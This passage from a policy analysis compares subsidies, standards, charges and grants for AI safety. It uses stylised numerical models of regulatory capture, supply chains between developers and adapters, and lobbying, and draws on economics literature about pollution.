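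The two losses are almost equal, but taxpayers bear the first, while the second leaves the public with half the safety it thinks it has. For a risk such as an engineered disease, the second is more dangerous. This is a point in favor of subsidies, but it assumes the subsidy is high enough to induce the real effort as well.

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, who favors tax credits for safety research, concedes that the most serious objection to them is the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational to design elaborate schemes for diverting a modest credit, especially given the risk to their reputation. This reply does not address developers who claim the credit for work they were already doing. Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal have designed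 audits to deal with that problem, so the credit depends on auditors as much as a standard does.

Public promises are also unreliable. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to its team working on controlling superintelligence, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1 to 2 percent.

The government also has to estimate what safety effort costs, which gives a subsidy an advantage over a fixed standard. Suppose effort costs the developer twice as much as the regulator believes, so that *s* units cost *s*². The best level for society is then 5. A standard of 10 would cost 100 and bring benefits of 100, so welfare would be 0, compared with 9 if the developer made its own choice of 1 unit. A subsidy of 8 per unit would lead the developer to choose 5, and welfare would be 13 even after the cost of public funds.

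Economists have long made this argument for taxes, holding that taxes on harm are better than direct regulation when the state does not know what it costs companies to reduce the harm. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) defend this view in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* against a later one, associated with Martin Weitzman, that either can be better. In their account, one argument for the later view holds only if the state must tax every unit of harm at the same rate, even when the harm rises unevenly.

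A charge has the same advantage as a subsidy, because the advantage comes from setting a price. If the developer had to pay 8 for each unit of effort below 10, it would also choose 5 when effort was expensive, and welfare would be 25 because no public money was involved. The government would need to enforce the charge and to know how much harm each missing unit does to others. For frontier models, that harm is probably harder to estimate than the developer's costs.

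### More than one company

Several companies usually contribute to the safety of one AI product. A developer trains a general model, and another company adapts it, for example to answer a bank's or hospital's customers. A government might regulate only the company that adapts the model, because that company is closest to the people who could be hurt. Laufer and colleagues show how a weak standard of this kind can make the product less safe than it would be with no standard.

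In the simplest version of the model, the developer brings the product to some level of safety and the adapter can then add more. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue that grows with the product's final safety. Suppose each company receives 2 for every unit of final safety and adding *x* units costs *x*²/2. This example fixes the shares for simplicity, but in the model the companies bargain over the split before either invests.

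| | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Product must reach 3.5, adapter responsible | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Developer must add 3, product must reach 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

In the second row, the developer knows that the law will make the adapter reach 3.5 in any case, so it adds no safety of its own and saves the cost. The adapter has to supply all the safety, and the product ends up less safe than before. With these numbers, a standard below 3 changes nothing, one between 3 and 4 makes the product less safe, and only a stricter one could help.

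The developer's profit rises from 6 to 7 in the backfiring case, so a developer has a commercial reason to argue that governments should regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. A regulator that accepts this argument may believe it is being strict. In the running example, industry influence only makes the standard too low, but in Laufer and colleagues' model it could lead to a standard that applies to the wrong company and does harm.

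A subsidy avoids the backfire. If the government paid the developer 1 for each unit of safety it added, the developer would add 3 and the adapter would still add 2, for a final safety of 5. But the standard in the last row of the table, which binds both companies, does better without public money. Each company wants the other to add more, and the standard assures each that the other will, so both earn more. In this model, a subsidy is therefore preferable to a badly placed standard, but a well-placed standard is preferable to both.

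*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies the same supply chain and finds that a safety standard does not backfire there. One provider sells a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost those companies money, and more safety training by either the provider or the companies makes accidents rarer. When the law requires the companies to do a minimum amount of safety training, the provider invests at least as much in safety as before.

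Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and their less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events may also matter. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before bargaining over its fee, so it can charge customers for the safety work it has saved them. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before investing. Real contracts for AI models vary, so neither result settles whether a weak standard on adapters would backfire.

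Tsoy also compares the main policies directly:

| Policy | Safety investment | Companies' profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard or audit | Rises if the standard is demanding enough | Fall if it is too strict | Little |
| Larger fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | None |
| Subsidy for safety work | Rises | Rise | Needed |

Very strict rules could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy is especially useful when the provider supplies many companies, because they all benefit from its safety work but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the industry could fund part of the subsidy, but this would bring back some of the opposition that subsidies are meant to avoid.

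Tsoy's comparison of subsidies and standards assumes perfect enforcement, which leaves out the main weakness of standards, and it doesn't include a regulator who might favor the companies. It also excludes catastrophic risk and looks at smaller errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Customers notice many of these errors, so the market already rewards companies for preventing them. Subsidies and standards may compare differently when the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

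Developers also race each other, and subsidizing safety work does not remove the reward for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each gain from reaching very advanced AI first but share the risk of catastrophe. They start by putting 5 percent of their computing power into safety research. Making all three put in 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, while a shared limit on their capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent.

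These probabilities come from an invented scenario, and the size of the gap reflects Gan's assumptions. Half of the safety learning at the starting level happens with time alone, which makes delay very productive. The common rule also stretches the race from 18 months to 69, and the model leaves out what customers lose by waiting. But the scenario illustrates how a subsidy or a standard for safety effort can succeed completely and still leave developers racing. Only a rule about speed, or a payment conditional on going slower, would address that directly.

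*Roles for third parties* points out that developers in a race may prefer a harsher penalty for everyone if that is what it takes to stop their rivals from cutting corners. A subsidy can also support an agreement not to cut corners, but taxpayers then pay developers to do what they would have agreed to do for nothing.

### A regulator under influence

A regulator with a capture weight λ sets the standard at (10 + 2λ)/(1 + λ), which falls toward 2 as λ grows. The same regulator treats a subsidy very differently. When the government pays *s* − 2 per unit to get *s* units, the developer's profit is *s*²/2, so the regulator maximizes

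10.6*s* − 0.8*s*² + λ*s*²/2.

The first two terms are social welfare, including the cost of public funds. The maximum is at *s* = 10.6/(1.6 − λ), which rises with λ.

| Capture weight λ | Standard | Welfare | Effort under the subsidy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 6.6 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 48.7 | 7.9 | 33.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 46.4 | 9.6 | 27.9 |
| 1 | 6 | 42 | 17.7 | −62 |

At a capture weight of 1, the government pays the developer 15.7 for each of 17.7 units of safety work, a total of about 277. The developer's balance is 156. The last units cost far more than they are worth to anyone, but the regulator buys them as a way of paying the developer.

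Industry influence can weaken the standard only until the developer returns to the 2 units it would have chosen anyway, so welfare never falls below 18, its level with no policy. Influence over the subsidy reduces welfare below 18 once the capture weight passes about 0.66. The public would then be better off with no policy, which Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. In their terms, capture of the standard is always weak.

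The best reply is that legislatures set budgets. If Congress capped the subsidy at 30.6, the amount an impartial regulator would spend, a regulator with a capture weight of 1 could buy only 6.6 units, and welfare would stay at 35, below the 42 under the influenced standard. The capped subsidy becomes the better policy once the capture weight is above about 2.1, where the standard has fallen to about 4.5. So a subsidy can be the safer choice when the agency is heavily captured and the legislature is not, but such a legislature could also write the standard into law itself.

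Capping the subsidy also leaves its conditions open to industry influence. Suppose Congress fixed a grant of 32 for any developer that met a safety level set by the regulator. With a capture weight of 1, the regulator would require 6 units instead of 10. The developer would spend 8 to qualify and keep the other 24. Welfare would be 32.4, compared with 42 if the same regulator had set a standard of 6 and paid nothing.

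Fredriksson (1997), in *Environmental Policy Choice*, reached a related conclusion about pollution. The model follows Grossman and Helpman's, but the government can tax pollution and subsidize the cost of reducing it. Industry and environmentalists each have a lobby, while ordinary workers are too numerous to organize.

Without lobbies, the government sets the tax equal to the harm from pollution and offers no subsidy, because the tax is enough on its own. Lobbying normally leads it to add a subsidy. Industry always gains from the subsidy. Environmentalists gain too if it reduces pollution, and they can gain even if it increases pollution, provided a higher tax accompanies it. The workers help pay for the subsidy and get nothing from it. Fredriksson concludes that these subsidies serve mainly to redistribute money.

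In the running example, suppose the regulator gives an extra weight of 0.5 to the developer's profit and the same extra weight to the benefit that safety brings to other people. The two lobbies push a standard in opposite directions, and it stays at 10. Both want a larger subsidy, however, so under a subsidy effort rises to 13.3 and the cost to taxpayers reduces welfare to about zero. A coalition of developers and safety advocates in favor of public money for safety would look like a rare agreement and might be sincere, but taxpayers would pay for it.

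Fredriksson cites a survey that counted 40 subsidy systems for reducing pollution in a sample of developed countries. These subsidies fit the model, but they also fit simpler explanations, such as governments wanting to protect jobs while companies adjusted. The results also depend on the 0.3 in the running example, which is the cost to society of raising taxes. If that cost were lower, the overshoot would begin at a slightly lower capture weight, because the regulator would see spending as less costly, but each wasted payment would also do less damage.

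Oates and Portney (2001), in *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy*, describe a 1998 model by Toke Aidt in which competition between lobbies leads the government to an efficient policy, as long as each lobby faithfully represents its members, but they call fully efficient results special cases. With AI safety subsidies, taxpayers would be the group without a lobby.

### Which policy companies prefer

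Companies do not always prefer subsidies to other policies, as Stigler argued about the oil industry's import quotas. In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a similar argument about pollution. As Oates and Portney summarize it, companies would generally prefer limits on polluting output to a tax on pollution if the limits also kept out new competitors. The limits could then work like a cartel and raise the existing companies' profits.

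A tax also charges companies for the harm that a standard permits. Suppose the model in the running example still does 20 of harm to other people when the developer makes 10 units of effort. The developer would pay nothing for that harm under a standard of 10, but another 20 under a tax on harm. A company that expects one or the other will therefore ask for the standard, so its support does not mean that it wanted to be regulated.

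Two comments on Buchanan and Tullock's article share its title, *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*. Yohe restates the claim that regulated companies prefer quantity limits and have the means to press politicians for them, and adds that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely well founded when costs are uncertain. Main and Baird (1976) found a mistake in the article's example of two consumers choosing between equal quotas and a tax, but it does not affect the argument about companies.

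The larger weakness is political. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) object in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* that Buchanan and Tullock worked out what industry wanted and assumed that industry would get it. In the 1997 paper's account, how much support legislators supply for a policy depends on their beliefs, their voters and what else they could do with their time.

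Buchanan and Tullock compared limits with taxes, so their argument has little direct bearing on subsidies. In the running example, the developer gains 48 from the subsidy and loses 32 under the standard, a difference of 80. It would prefer the standard only if the standard drove out rivals and their exit was worth more than 80 to it. Most developers would therefore prefer the subsidy. But a leading developer might prefer a standard that a smaller rival could not meet, and a company that already does most of what the standard requires would lose little under it.

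Oates and Portney doubt that industry usually originates rules that cost it so much. They think pollution laws came largely from damage that the public could see or feared, and that industry shaped the details. They mention one contrary argument, that industry pushed for federal air pollution standards in 1970 to stop states from setting stricter ones. AI developers now have a similar reason to ask Congress for a single national rule.

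### Using both

A subsidy can also make a standard work better. Suppose legislators will accept a fine of at most 5 and inspectors catch 40 percent of violations. The expected penalty is then at most 2, so the highest enforceable standard is 4, and welfare is 32.

Now suppose the government gives the developer a grant of 10 and takes it back if inspectors find a violation. A developer that breaks the rule risks losing 15 instead of 5, so the expected penalty rises to 6. The highest enforceable standard rises to about 5.5, and welfare rises to 36.7, even after subtracting the 3 it costs to raise the money. Without a standard, there would be no violation that could make the developer lose the grant, so the grant would only reduce welfare by 3.

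| Chance that inspectors catch a violation | Welfare without the grant | Welfare with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

The grant is worth more when inspections are better, so it complements them, but it is a substitute for a larger fine. A fine of 15 with no grant would enforce the same standard of 5.5 and save the 3 spent on the grant. The grant makes sense when legislators or courts will not allow a larger fine, or when a developer could not pay one. Even a company that could not pay a larger fine has at least the amount of the grant to lose if it receives the money in advance.

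The threat to take back a grant works only if somebody carries it out, and the FAA had not claimed the extra money in its Boeing settlement by 2019. A regulator under industry influence has an even stronger reason to let a developer keep a grant, because it values the payment to the developer for its own sake.

Subsidies can also lower the cost of complying with safety standards. A developer that discovers a better way to test models pays for all of the research, while its rivals can copy the result. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers and the large upfront costs among the reasons developers do too little safety research. A standard that sets how much each company must do for its own models does not solve this shortfall, but a grant that requires the company to publish its methods could.

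If publicly funded research halved the cost of every level of safety effort, obeying a standard of 10 would cost the developer 9 instead of 32. An expected penalty of 20, which was too weak to enforce that standard before, would then be more than enough. Funding such research may be the best use of safety subsidies, because the results help every developer instead of rewarding a favored one. The research also gives the regulator better tests.

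A government can reward developers without spending money. Brundage and colleagues discuss safe harbors, under which a developer that finds its own violation through regular audits, reports it quickly and fixes it can receive a smaller penalty or none. Some cases involving serious violations or bad faith would not qualify. The government gives up some or all of the penalty in return for information that its inspectors might never have found. But developers have this incentive to report only if they expect that violations they hide would be caught and penalized.

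A regulator could also fund subsidies by charging the industry. Fredriksson and Sterner (2005), in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment*, studied a pollution tax that is refunded to companies in proportion to their output, so cleaner companies get back more than they paid. Suppose two AI developers with equal sales pay safety charges of 10 and 30. Each gets back half of the total, or 20, so the careful developer gains 10 and the careless one loses 10. The careful developer might then lobby for higher charges, and the industry would no longer be united against them.

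Refunds in proportion to sales would also reward developers for selling more, which is a drawback if wider use of AI adds to the risk. The regulator would still have to measure how careful each developer was, and the two would argue over the measurement.

Combining policies can also go wrong, because a change in one affects lobbying over the other. *How Pollution Taxes may Increase Pollution and Reduce Net Revenues* (Fredriksson 2001) shows that a higher pollution tax can lead to a different subsidy, and that pollution can rise as a result. A government therefore cannot judge a stricter AI standard separately from the compensation that developers win in return. If that compensation is free computing power, it could easily advance capabilities more than the standard improves safety.

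### When legislators will not pass a standard

The most practical argument for subsidies is that a country may be able to get them when it cannot get a standard. Arbel calls this "catalytic regulation", and the April 2026 essay proposes four kinds of incentive:

- tax credits for safety research, modeled on the credit for developing drugs for rare diseases in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983;
- a tax credit for customers who buy certified AI systems, for example 10 percent of what they spend;
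- government contracts and faster security clearances for developers that lead on safety, and patent rules that reward them for sharing their methods;
- prizes, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year.

Arbel presents these incentives as additions to mandates rather than replacements. Credits would pay for developing tests that don't yet exist, and certified practices could become the standard of reasonable care that courts use in negligence cases. Both would make a later mandate easier to write. Arbel argues that the incentives have little downside and don't rule out other policies.

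The historical examples support combining incentives with rules more than using incentives alone. Companies that took the orphan drug credit still had to prove to the FDA that their drugs were safe and effective. Tax credits for efficient appliances existed alongside mandatory federal efficiency standards. Volvo, as Arbel notes, fitted three-point seat belts nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars, but most other companies had not followed voluntarily.

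The evidence on prizes is weaker than it looks. Arbel cites a government-commissioned estimate that the Baldrige award for quality produced benefits 820 times its cost. But customers pay for better quality because they benefit from it, while much of the benefit of AI safety goes to people who aren't customers. Arbel also cites a voluntary workplace safety program whose members have injury rates about half their industries' average. But workplaces have to meet the program's standards to join, so many were probably already safer than average.

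The political premise has weakened since Arbel wrote. In April there was little organized support in Washington for binding rules, but the bills now before Congress and the midterm results have made them more likely. A standard could still easily fail in the Senate or be vetoed, but subsidies may also be hard to pass. Keohane and colleagues' account suggests that legislators will support less of what their voters dislike, and voters who expect AI to do more harm than good may not want to pay some of the world's most valuable companies to be careful. A tax credit is easier to pass than a grant because it attracts less attention, but that also makes it harder to monitor.

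Supporters of standards reasonably argue that incentives can make a later mandate harder to pass, because developers who receive a safety credit can cite it as evidence that the problem is already being handled. Developers will also lobby to keep the credit's conditions loose. Supporters of incentives can answer that an imperfect credit is better than waiting years for a law, and they are probably right if the budget is small and fixed. In the running example, moving from 2 to 6.6 units raises welfare from 18 to 35, and a country that cannot pass any standard would give up that gain by refusing to subsidize safety.

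Subsidies and standards both depend on honest measurement of safety, and a generous subsidy makes that harder. Suppose a developer sells $5 billion of AI services a year to American businesses and its customers receive Arbel's 10 percent credit. The certificate is worth $500 million a year to the developer and its customers together, 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. A private certifier that depended on the developer for its fees would face the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat, with far more money at stake. Random assignment, payment from a central fund and repeat tests would be as necessary for awarding the credit as for imposing a fine.
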